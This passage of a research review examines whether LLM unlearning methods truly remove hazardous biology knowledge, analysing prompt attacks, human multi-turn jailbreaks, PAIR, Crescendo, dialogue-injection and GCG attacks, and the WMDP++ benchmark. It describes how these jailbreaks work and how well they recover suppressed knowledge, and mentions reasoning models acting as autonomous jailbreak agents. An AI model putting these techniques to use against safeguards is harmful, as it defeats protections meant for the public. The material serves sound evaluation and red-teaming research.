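A model with no knowledge of the subject has a 25% chance of guessing each answer correctly. If it gives a readable answer to 40% of the questions, it scores 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. A prompt that gets it to answer every question readably raises its score to 25%. This 150% increase in accuracy comes entirely from the additional readable answers.

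Doshi and Stickland report both overall accuracy and accuracy on answered questions, so dividing the first by the second gives the share of questions answered. The last column below counts each unanswered question as 25% correct, as if the model had guessed. All figures are for WMDP biology, before and after applying the best prompt.

| Model and best prompt | Accuracy | Share answered | Correct when answered | Accuracy with credit for guessing |
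|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU: Hindi translation | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 39.1% → 32.1% | 30.3% → 31.5% |
| Zephyr, LLMU: Bengali translation | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | 68.9% → 33.3% | 36.8% → 31.3% |
| Llama, RMU: five mathematics examples | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% | 26.7% → 28.8% |
| Llama, LLMU: Hindi translation | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% | 26.7% → 43.2% |

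The Hindi translation doubled the accuracy of the RMU version of Zephyr, but nearly all of the gain came from fixing the format. On a scale adjusted to give credit for guessing, the gain is 1.2 points, less than luck alone could produce when a tester picks the best of 42 prompts. The LLMU version of Zephyr did worse under its "best" prompt. The attack did succeed on the LLMU version of Llama, which gained 16.5 points, closing about 37% of the gap to the original model's 71.0%. RMU was also vulnerable on the Wikipedia biology task, where five worked examples from jurisprudence raised the RMU version of Llama from 28.7% to 40.4% on the same adjusted scale.

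Doshi and Stickland's method of choosing models made the problem worse. They trained until they found a version that scored under 20% on the unlearning benchmark and still did reasonably well on general tests. A model that had lost all the knowledge but still chose answer letters would have scored about 25%, too high to qualify. The rule therefore favored models that had stopped giving readable answers. The exception is the RMU version of Zephyr for WMDP, which they took ready-made from Li and colleagues.

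Doshi and Stickland concluded that unlearning methods learn a "filter" that blocks harmful questions and leaves the information in place. Their prompts support this better for LLMU than for RMU. Their best evidence on RMU is a tampering attack: fine-tuning on ordinary web text brought the RMU version of Zephyr to 65.7% on WMDP biology, against 66.3% for the original. The knowledge was still in the model, although 42 prompts had recovered hardly any of it.

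### Text, letter probabilities and probes

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, reused most of these recipes in a test designed to separate format from knowledge. They covered three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3) and eight unlearning methods: RMU, ELM, TAR, RR, GradDiff, PB&J (PullBack & proJect), RepNoise (Representation Noising) and a version of RMU with added adversarial training.

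They scored each answer twice, once from the text, accepting only a reply of exactly A, B, C or D, and once from the probabilities of those four letters. For some models, they also trained probes on the activations at each layer.

For the RMU version of Zephyr, 36.9% of replies to the unmodified questions were in a valid format, and 38.7% of those were correct. On the remaining questions, choosing the letter with the highest probability gave the correct answer 25.2% of the time, about chance, so the model's probabilities didn't favor the right letter when it wrote gibberish. The wording of the questions it did answer may have set off less of RMU's noise, though Jang and colleagues didn't test this.

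Their results also include a clear example of format repair. One Hindi translation raised the accuracy of the RMU model's written answers from 14.3% to 15.9%, because the model gave a valid answer to half the questions instead of 37%. Measured by letter probabilities, its accuracy fell from 30.2% to 28.0%. Jang and colleagues argue that format explains many of the recoveries that earlier studies reported.

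They then asked whether Doshi and Stickland's explanation fits ELM, and concluded that it doesn't. More than 90% of ELM's replies were in a valid format, but only about 30% were correct. This is consistent with a method that trains models to imitate ignorance, but not with a filter that stops them from answering.

But a filter can also work by making the model give wrong answers, and ELM turned out to have something like such a filter. When Jang and colleagues put Hindi filler text before the unmodified English questions, the ELM version of Zephyr scored 57.3%, up from about 30%. The original Zephyr scores 66.5%, so this one prompt recovered roughly three quarters of the gap. The filler is placeholder text for page layouts. It contains no biology and was the same for every question, so it can't have supplied the answers. ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3 also improved, from 29–34% to 47–59%.

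Nobody has explained why Hindi filler works so well on ELM. English and Latin filler brought the Zephyr version only to about 40%, and translating the questions into Hindi didn't help. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way Hindi text splits into tokens may disrupt the suppression. Hindi script often takes many more tokens than English, so the filler's length might also explain the effect. Testing a long English filler would help distinguish these two explanations.

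Jang and colleagues describe ELM as suppressing knowledge at the output, but adding Hindi filler let probes read much more of the knowledge from the internal activations. This suggests that ELM obscures the knowledge well before the output, and that the filler stops it from doing so. The result also weakens the case for treating a failed probe as evidence of removal. Probes on the RMU model found nothing in this study, as in the one by Li and colleagues, but a tester who had probed ELM only on the unmodified questions would have been misled.

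Worked examples had little effect in Jang and colleagues' tests, although they were among the most effective attacks in Doshi and Stickland's. Jang and colleagues took their examples from WMDP biology itself, so the examples may have triggered the suppression before the model reached the question.

Multiple-choice scoring also never shows what a model would write without options to choose from. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) recommends adding free-form answers for this reason. Free-form answers need careful scoring too. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), many facts looked almost inaccessible when only an exact match counted as correct, but scoring by meaning still revealed clear traces of them.

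### What an average hides

Jang and colleagues' main chart for RMU and ELM shows the average over all the reworded prompts, with Hindi filler in a separate panel. Without the separate panel, ELM would have looked robust. An invented example shows why. Two unlearned models each score 30% on the unmodified questions, and a tester tries ten prompts on both:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
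| Poem | 29% | 32% |
| Conversation | 30% | 33% |
| Everyday words | 31% | 31% |
| Letters for technical terms | 28% | 34% |
| French translation | 30% | 33% |
| Korean translation | 29% | 32% |
| Farsi translation | 31% | 32% |
| English filler | 30% | 33% |
| Latin filler | 28% | 31% |
| Hindi filler | 58% | 33% |
| **Average** | **32.4%** | **32.4%** |
| **Highest** | **58%** | **34%** |

The averages are identical, but an attacker who has found the last prompt can use it for every question and will get far more correct answers from model A. The real ELM results look much like model A's. Across 17 altered prompts, the Zephyr version's accuracy, measured by letter probabilities, averages about 33%, and the highest is 57%.

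The highest score across prompts is the one that matters for a claim of removal. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) introduces the WMDP++ benchmark, includes example questions among its attacks, and reports the highest accuracy over a set of jailbreaks. The highest of many scores is partly luck, but a tester can correct for this by choosing the best prompt on half of the questions and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

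### Robustness that comes from damage

A model can also resist every prompt because it has become bad at answering questions in general. Jang and colleagues checked for this with tinyMMLU, a selection of 100 MMLU questions. These are their results for eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored by letter probabilities, with the best of ten altered prompts:

| Method | WMDP biology, unmodified | Best altered prompt | tinyMMLU |
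|---|---|---|---|
| PB&J | 32.3% | 35.2% (poem) | 61.2% |
| RR | 32.4% | 32.7% (Latin filler) | 58.5% |
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% (Hindi filler) | 58.1% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 29.9% (everyday words) | 53.3% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 30.0% | 31.7% (letters for terms) | 50.1% |
| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% (Hindi filler) | 49.6% |
| GradDiff | 27.4% | 28.8% (letters for terms) | 45.6% |
| RepNoise | 25.3% | 26.8% (Latin filler) | 37.2% |

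The original Llama model scored 65.1% on the full MMLU in Doshi and Stickland's tests. If tinyMMLU is comparable, RepNoise has removed about 70% of the model's general knowledge, measured by its score above guessing. The model's resistance to rewording is therefore almost no evidence about its knowledge of hazardous biology, because it would probably also fail a reworded geography test. The same doubt applies to GradDiff and, less strongly, to TAR. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points in the last column mean little.

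General damage can't explain why the results for PB&J and RR barely changed under the altered prompts, since both kept most of their general ability. RMU's results barely changed either, and its Zephyr version scored about 61% on tinyMMLU. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU removed the knowledge. But Łucki and colleagues recovered much of it with a prompt fitted to RMU, so the altered prompts failed because they didn't suit the method. Filler leaves the trigger words in a question, and a poem usually does too.

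### Translation with a known reference

Translating the questions had little effect on most of the WMDP models, and Che and colleagues' translation and many-shot attacks (long runs of worked examples) also failed. These failures are hard to interpret because neither Doshi and Stickland's tables nor Jang and colleagues' tables include the original models' scores on the translated questions. If a seven-billion-parameter model handles Telugu poorly, it may fail a question in Telugu even though it retains the relevant knowledge.

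Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, avoided this by teaching models invented facts in one language, unlearning them in the same language and then asking about them in up to 174 combinations of language and script. They could also train a reference model that had never seen the facts. Their measure is the share of access left,

R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_taught − p_reference),

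where each p is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer. The measure doesn't depend on what the model writes, so a broken answer format can't distort it in the way it distorted the earlier scores. An R of 0 means that the unlearned model matches the reference, and 1 − R is the share removed.

| Method | Removed in the language of unlearning | Removed when question and answer are in another language | Access left in the worst language |
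|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

RMU appeared to remove all access to the knowledge in the language used for unlearning, but it left three quarters of that access in the language where it worked least well. When only the question was translated and the answer stayed in the original language, RMU removed 91.1% of the access. A figure above 100% means the model gave the correct answer less probability than the reference did, which can be a sign of damage.

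The percentages for other languages are based on small differences. Teaching a fact in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.82 in that language, but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. The "75.4% left" may therefore describe access that was weak to begin with.

A comparison within one language doesn't have this weakness. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in Roman letters, with the answers kept in the usual Hindi script. In one example, the probability of the correct answer to a romanized question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but for the same question in Hindi script it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955, so the unlearning depended on the script of the question. English wording also mattered, but less. After unlearning, the probability of the correct answer was 0.827 for a request beginning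 "Tell me" and 0.621 for a reordered version of the question.

Unlearning partly carries over between languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports stronger transfer between languages that appear to share internal representations, with a correlation of 0.50. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) tested NPO with eight base languages and, for each of them, found facts that were inaccessible in the base language but still accessible in languages left out of the unlearning.

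### Fixed prompt sets in 2026

Researchers still use fixed sets of prompts to support claims of robustness. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) propose an unlearning method that updates only the layers with the highest ratio of gradient size on the forget set to gradient size on the retain set. To test it, they put the questions inside four kinds of jailbreak wrapper: role-play, instructions to ignore earlier instructions, requests to extract data, and added suffixes. They count a leak when the reply's word-overlap score with the forgotten answer exceeds 0.30.

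The new method had a leakage rate of 11.6% under the wrappers on a small Llama model that had to forget facts from TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark. The rate was 16.5% for SURE+NPO and 19.8% for LUNAR, two rival methods. The new method's rate was 8.7% with no wrapper, 10.3% with paraphrased questions, and 10.9% with other question templates.

This design can show that the new method leaks less than its rivals under these four wrappers, and that plain questions understate the leakage. It doesn't put an upper limit on what an attacker could obtain, and Ranjan and colleagues didn't adapt any wrapper to their method. An attacker who knew which layers had changed might obtain much more, as Łucki and colleagues did against RMU.

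The 11.6% is also an average over the four wrappers, so one wrapper could have leaked more than that. If three of them leaked at the plain rate of 8.7%, the fourth would have leaked 20.3% (4 × 11.6 − 3 × 8.7). Some of the 11.6% may also come from wrong answers that happen to share enough words with the right ones. Ranjan and colleagues can't rule this out because they report no leakage rate for a model that never saw the facts.

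## Human testers in long conversations

Unlike a fixed set of prompts, a human tester can adapt to each of the model's replies. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers held open-ended conversations with an RMU model and got correct answers to more biology questions than six automated attacks combined. This is good evidence that RMU had left knowledge in the model, but weaker evidence that people are better attackers than programs, because the two sides had different tools, time limits and numbers of tries.

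### Red-teaming and HarmBench

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), Ganguli and colleagues released a dataset of 38,961 attacks on language models in 2022. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes, however, that crowdsourced attacks can follow templates that add little coverage.

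Human testers are expensive, so researchers usually run automated attacks on a standard benchmark. *HarmBench* (2024), a list of harmful behaviors with a fixed scoring procedure, is a common choice for testing refusals. It launched with a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models. Some behaviors are bare requests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) explains that others place the harmful aim in a realistic context. Li, Han and colleagues used 240 behaviors: 54 on misinformation, 53 on illegal activities, 52 on cybercrime, 42 on chemistry and biology, and 39 on harassment and other harms.

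The testers worked in a chat window and saw only the model's replies. For each behavior, one tester had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer. If the attempt succeeded only in part, a second tester started again without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer then checked each claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester started over and a second reviewer judged the result. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the final check and could reject a claimed success but not reverse a rejection.

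The researchers tested four defenses built on Llama 3: RR, LAT, DERTA and CYGNET. LAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations. DERTA trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful reply. CYGNET is a commercial system that, like RR, uses circuit breaking. The middle column counts a behavior if any of the six automated attacks succeeded.

| Defense | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
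|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) |

The grading probably understates how often the human testers succeeded, since GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved. The automated results also predicted the human results poorly. CYGNET had looked stronger than RR in the automated tests, but the human testers broke it more often.

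Answering most of these requests takes no rare knowledge, so a successful jailbreak usually shows only that the tester got past a refusal. A different test is needed to find out whether hazardous knowledge is still in the weights.

### The biology experiment

For that test, Li, Han and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took 43 biology questions from WMDP and removed the answer options, so the model had to write its answer. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity, and 30 minutes was too short for them. The researchers therefore lifted the time limit, let each tester choose questions that nobody else was working on, and stopped after 240 hours in total. They graded the answers by hand because the HarmBench grading prompt wasn't suited to technical biology.

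The testers' success rate was 39.6 percentage points above that of the best single automated attack and 25.6 points above that of all six combined, or about 17 and 11 of the 43 questions. The rate was lower than against any of the four refusal defenses, so it was below 51.7%. If each question counts once, the testers succeeded on between 17 and 22 questions. The most likely number is 21, because 85.7% of the successes took more than one turn, and 21 is the only count in that range that gives this percentage (18 of 21).

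These successes go beyond what Łucki and colleagues achieved with their attack text, because the testers got the model to write out correct answers rather than just pick the right multiple-choice options. A model is also unlikely to guess the right answer when it has no options to choose from.

The size of the human advantage is uncertain, though. If the testers succeeded on 21 questions and the automated attacks on 10, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 6 to 45 percentage points. The six automated attacks were also easy to beat. Their designers built them mainly to get past refusals, and Li, Han and colleagues ran them with default settings. One was GCG, whose standard form is unlikely to work against RMU's noise. None used several turns, because the code for Crescendo, an automated method that does, wasn't yet public. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of using people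 from the effect of using several turns.

### What a conversation adds

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the model's reply at turn t as

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}),

where M is the model, q_t is the tester's new message and H_{t−1} is the conversation so far. The tester chooses q_t after reading the earlier replies, while the author of a single prompt has to get everything right in advance. The history also contains text that the model wrote itself, which a chat user can't simply insert. And each message can look harmless on its own, which matters because developers often carry out refusal training on short exchanges.

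Against RMU, the feedback seems to have mattered more than persuasion. In a survey after the experiment, testers said that approaches that normally get past refusals did little here. Certain words made the model produce gibberish, and testers could find out which ones and avoid them. Doshi and Stickland, and Jang and colleagues, had also replaced technical terms, but by a fixed rule, and this had hardly any effect on RMU. Only three testers commented on RMU, so the evidence that feedback mattered more is anecdotal, but it fits the success Łucki and colleagues had when they garbled only the trigger words.

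If feedback is the main benefit, a finished conversation should still work when someone pastes its messages into a single prompt. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tried this with the 537 successful conversations that Li, Han and colleagues had published. They dropped the model's replies, arranged the tester's messages in one of three formats, and sent the result to four models. These are the attack success rates:

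| Model | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python script | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

The single prompt and the conversation seem to have worked about equally well, since the single prompt did better in six of the 12 comparisons and worse in the other six. Ha and colleagues emphasize a gain of up to 17.5 points for the single prompt, but that figure compares three tries with the single prompt to one with the conversation. The single prompt's answers were also sometimes less harmful. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the conversations earned the maximum harmfulness score, compared with at most 22.9% of the single prompts in any one format.

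These single prompts contain everything the testers had learned during their conversations, so the result suggests that back-and-forth helps mainly in finding a prompt that works. Some approaches that build on a refusal still needed several turns. The published conversations leave out much of the biology, so nobody knows whether the successes against RMU would also work as single prompts.

*MultiBreak* (2026) reports that conversations expose more weaknesses than single prompts with the same harmful aims. But a separate program wrote those single prompts, so the quality of the writing may explain the difference.

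### The missing baseline

Li, Han and colleagues measured the original Llama model and its RMU version on multiple-choice tests, but report no score for the original on the 43 open questions. Without that score, nobody can calculate how much of the gap between the two models the testers closed. Suppose the RMU model can answer none of the questions unaided and the testers succeeded on 21. They would have closed about half the gap if the original could answer all 43, and 84% of it if the original could answer only 25. Some of the questions the testers failed on may have been too hard for a model with eight billion parameters.

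The successes also need a control, because over many turns a tester might describe a concept so fully that a model could work out the answer. A tester who knows little biology is less likely to do this, unless they have seen the answer key. Researchers could check by replaying the successful conversations on a model known to lack the knowledge. Leaked answers probably don't explain all the successes, since other methods have also recovered knowledge from RMU models, but the experiment can't show how much knowledge remained.

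### Later comparisons of people and programs

Extra tries alone can greatly raise an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests, compared with 31% in an earlier study that used a single try.

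Success rates also depend on the judge and on the limits set for the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that one automated conversation method succeeded on 93.1% of HarmBench behaviors against Llama-3-8B when scored by its own judge, but on only 25.2% when three judges had to agree. Another method's success rate fell from 76.6% to 45.3% when they lowered its limit from 50 messages to 10 and barred it from starting over. The Scale AI study limited people by time and programs by computing steps, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

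In 2025, Nasr and colleagues gave people and an automated search the same 29 prompt injection tasks, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Together, the people succeeded at every task, while the search succeeded at 69% of them within 800 queries. But the people came from a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the search ran only once per task. Of the three people who attempted all 29 tasks, the best succeeded at 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people try.

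Automated attacks had also improved since the Scale AI study. Nasr and colleagues trained a model to write attacks and reached a 100% success rate against RR on HarmBench, compared with 51.7% for the Scale AI testers. This comparison is also uneven, because the attacking model had 32 sessions of five tries for each behavior, but it shows that automated attacks can break RR too.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges on a public platform and found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled than the others, which would explain some of the difference.

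Human testers may also become less effective as models improve, as Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) forecast in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They based the forecast on more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. More capable attackers did better, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. But they tested no people, and represented a human attacker by a score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The forecast also may not apply to unlearning. A more capable model may be better at recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, but RMU doesn't rely on the model recognizing what the tester wants.

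### Cost, repeatability and failed attempts

The biology experiment took about 5.6 hours of work per question. At that rate, all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP would take about 7,100 hours, or roughly three and a half years of full-time work for one person. The average successful conversation lasted 20.5 minutes, so 21 of them account for about seven of the 240 hours. Most of the remaining time presumably went into failed attempts and learning how the model behaved. A team with a few days might have found very little and concluded that RMU was robust.

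Such a study is hard to repeat. The group of testers changed over time, and their skills varied. One tester found a reliable approach while attacking LAT, after finishing work on CYGNET, so the order in which testers attacked the defenses may have affected the ranking. Li, Han and colleagues published the weights of their RMU model, which lets others attack it. But they withheld the models' replies and many of the conversations on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, partly to comply with US export controls.

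The roughly 22 questions on which the testers' jailbreaks failed are weak evidence that RMU removed anything. Each question had at most one tester, who could spend little or no time on it. Li, Han and colleagues suspect that recovering highly technical knowledge requires attackers with experience in the field. A biologist might know other names for a concept, notice when an answer is partly right and ask a better follow-up question.

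## Prompts written by other models: the WMDP++ benchmark

For a few cents, a language model can do a human tester's job of reading each reply and adapting the next message. That makes it practical to run the same attacks on many unlearned models and compare them. Noam Diamant, Neta Glazer and Ethan Fetaya set out to do this in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, which introduced the WMDP++ benchmark in August 2026. They found large differences between methods that score similarly on ordinary WMDP questions. But they dropped the attack in which a model writes new prompts for each question, because those prompts gave away answers, and they ran their other conversational attacks mostly from scripts.

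### Attacker, target and judge

Most automated attacks of this kind involve three models. The attacker writes a message, the target (the model under test) replies, and the judge scores the reply. The attacker then uses the score to write a better message.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced a simple version called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The attacker starts with a forbidden request and instructions to obtain an answer through role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. PAIR then repeats four steps:

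1. The attacker writes a prompt and a short note on how it improves on the last one.
2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier rounds.
3. The judge decides whether the reply contains the forbidden content.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the reply and the verdict, and tries again.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these searches for each request, of up to three rounds each, so PAIR sent the target at most 90 prompts per request. Against Vicuna-13B, an open model with little safety training, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests, and its successes took ten prompts on average. GCG succeeded on 56% and needed about 256,000 queries. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Most successes came in the first or second round, so trying many different openings seems to have mattered more than refining them.

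These rates depend on the judge. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 exchanges and compared several judges with the majority verdict. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but it counted 16% of the failed attacks as successes. The researchers chose Llama Guard, which did so for only 7% but missed 47% of the real successes. A strict judge is reasonable for comparing attacks, but in a test of removal, the successes it misses make the model seem to have lost more of its harmful capabilities than it has.

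*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that takes place in a single conversation that the target can see. The attacker opens with a harmless question on the general subject, then asks for a little more each time, referring back to what the target has already written. In the automated version, GPT-4 writes the questions, using its past questions, summaries of the replies and the judge's scores. When the target refuses, the program deletes the question from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's notes, and the attacker tries something else. A second judge checks the first because GPT-4, as the first judge, sometimes acknowledged that a reply had completed the task but refused to mark it a success, saying that this would break its safety rules.

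Much of the attack's success comes from the target model's own earlier replies. Russinovich and colleagues showed this with a three-message conversation about swearing. The last message asked Llama 2 to write a paragraph "using it", where "it" meant a swear word already under discussion, and the model was 99.9% likely to comply. When the message named the word instead, the likelihood fell below 1%.

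On 50 requests to GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs on average and PAIR in 40.0%. Researchers still use Crescendo as a standard baseline, for example in *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026). The version in *PsychoPass* (2026) stops after eight turns and can delete at most two questions.

Dialogue Injection Attack (DIA), from Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), fakes part of the conversation history by inserting replies that the target model never wrote. It exploits the way a chat program joins all previous messages into one text, with markers showing who wrote each, for the model to continue. In DIA-I, the fake history contains the opening of a compliant answer, written by a helper model, and the attacker asks the target to continue it. DIA-II instead gives the target a word puzzle to solve first, which delays the harmful part of the answer to a point where the target is less likely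 to refuse. After a failed attempt, the helper model rewords the request. With ten tries per request, DIA succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B.

The choice of attacker model can matter as much as the choice of attack method. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models the same instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. DeepSeek-R1 got a maximally harmful answer from at least one target for 90% of the 70 requests, but Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%, largely because it kept telling the targets its plans. The overall success rate of 97% counts a request as successful if any of the 36 attacker-target pairings succeeded.

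Developers built these attacks to overcome refusals. Panfilov and colleagues found that a model's success as an attacker correlated more closely with its test scores in social science than in science and technology, which is consistent with the attacks working by persuasion. Persuasion may be much less useful against unlearning, as the human testers found when they attacked RMU.

### Hints in the prompt

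Diamant and colleagues first tried PAIR on WMDP. The attacker wrote a passage to go in front of each multiple-choice question, and sometimes the passage stated the answer. The researchers solved this by having the judging step check whether the target was only repeating a fact from the prompt. But other passages only hinted at the answer. The researchers didn't think they could reliably work around these hints, so they left PAIR out of the benchmark.

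Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest year, and the attacker writes that it has been studying why planets close to their star orbit so quickly. The passage doesn't mention Mercury, but a model can now choose it using only the order of the planets. A correct answer therefore no longer shows that the model has any information about the length of a planet's year.

PAIR's design encourages such hints. The attacker is an ordinary model that may know the subject well, and the search stops when a prompt produces the right answer. Hinting is an easy way to get that answer, so a longer search is likely to produce more hints. This matters less in a test of refusals, which measures whether the target is willing to answer.

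One safeguard is to test the target on facts that the attacker doesn't know. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught a small Llama model facts about invented authors and then applied four unlearning methods. The attacker had never seen these facts, but the judge still counted 72.8% of replies as leaks after NPO and 84.3% after RMU, compared with 87.5% without unlearning.

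These rates may overstate how much the models remembered. The judge scored leakage from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.2 as a success. When a person checked ten of its decisions, two supposed leaks were plausible but wrong answers, and the judge had missed one real leak. Gupta and colleagues also report no rate for a model that never learned the facts, and such a model might produce plausible wrong answers just as often.

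PAIR can also make a model look more ignorant than it is. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, took models that could answer questions in biology or mathematics, made them refuse, and measured how accurate their answers were after a jailbreak. They define the jailbreak tax as

(original accuracy − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / original accuracy.

On grade-school mathematics, the original Llama 3.1 70B scored 93.9%. The jailbreak tax for PAIR reached 91%, so only about 8% of the answers it obtained were correct. The model could still do the math, because a plain instruction to ignore the ban restored its answers with no loss of accuracy. PAIR had changed the questions so much that the model could no longer solve them. Nikolić and colleagues also tested a version that told the attacker to change only the text around the question, but that text is where Diamant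 and colleagues found the hints.

### Five methods under three attacks

WMDP++ compares RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. OrthoGrad adjusts each unlearning step to be perpendicular to the gradients of the retain set, which should limit damage to other knowledge. Diamant and colleagues attacked every model with DIA-I, Crescendo and the improved GCG from Łucki and colleagues, and scored the answers by the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters.

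Both conversational attacks used scripts instead of a live attacker. DIA-I placed the same forged conversation before every question. For Crescendo, Diamant and colleagues drew four messages from a prepared bank, replaced at most two of them if the target refused, and then asked the WMDP question. Such scripts are less likely to contain hints about a particular question, but they lack the detailed feedback that makes a live attacker useful.

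These are the results for biology, where the original Llama scores 69.1% and the original Zephyr 65.9%:

| Model and method | No attack | GCG | DIA-I | Crescendo | Share of the gap recovered by the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 7% |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 44% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 62% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 79% |
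| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 84% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 14% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 45.8% | 54.1% | 70% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 27.2% | 24.7% | 65% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 27.8% | 33.5% | None |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 47% |

RMU and SimNPO score about a point apart on Llama without an attack, but 32 points apart under the best attack. SimNPO would have ranked second of the five methods on an ordinary WMDP score, even though a prompt could still recover most of the knowledge.

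GCG was the best attack in 17 of the 20 tests across biology and cybersecurity. The clearest exception is ELM on Zephyr, where Crescendo reached 54.1% and GCG 49.3%. DIA-I also worked well on this model, as Hindi filler had in the study by Jang and colleagues. Crescendo, DIA-I and the Hindi filler have little in common except that each puts a lot of text before the question, so length may partly explain why they worked.

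Diamant and colleagues describe RMU on Llama as "robust erasure", but their own results for Zephyr are a reason for caution. Their GCG attack brought the RMU version of Zephyr to 36.4%, whereas Łucki and colleagues had reached 53.9% on an RMU version of the same model after tailoring the attack to it. Nobody knows how much a similarly tailored attack would recover from the Llama model.

The paper also concludes from the weak results of DIA-I and Crescendo that models are "relatively safe without full access". The scores don't support this. The SimNPO version of Llama answered exactly 314 biology questions correctly (24.67%) under DIA-I, under Crescendo, and with each of three sets of example questions placed before the test questions. The most likely explanation is that the model gave the same letter for every question, and that this letter happens to be correct 314 times. If so, these prompts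 had stopped the model from choosing among the options, and their failure isn't evidence about how much biology knowledge it retained. The same model scored 60.1% when GCG's text was placed before the questions.

### Boundary questions and damaged models

WMDP++ also includes boundary questions, safe questions on subjects close to the hazardous ones. MMLU covers so many subjects that a model could lose most of its knowledge of microbiology and still score well. Hazardous and general questions also differ so much that simple safeguards can tell them apart too easily. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes a filter that could separate WMDP's hazardous questions from the general ones by their level of expertise.

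 *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* therefore recommends benchmarks in which the material to forget and the material to keep are harder to separate.

To write the boundary questions, Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the hazardous questions in each subject into 25 topics and compose four safe questions on each. A human expert checked the 100 cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the 100 on biology. These are the biology results for Llama:

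| Version of Llama-3-8B | WMDP biology, best attack | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
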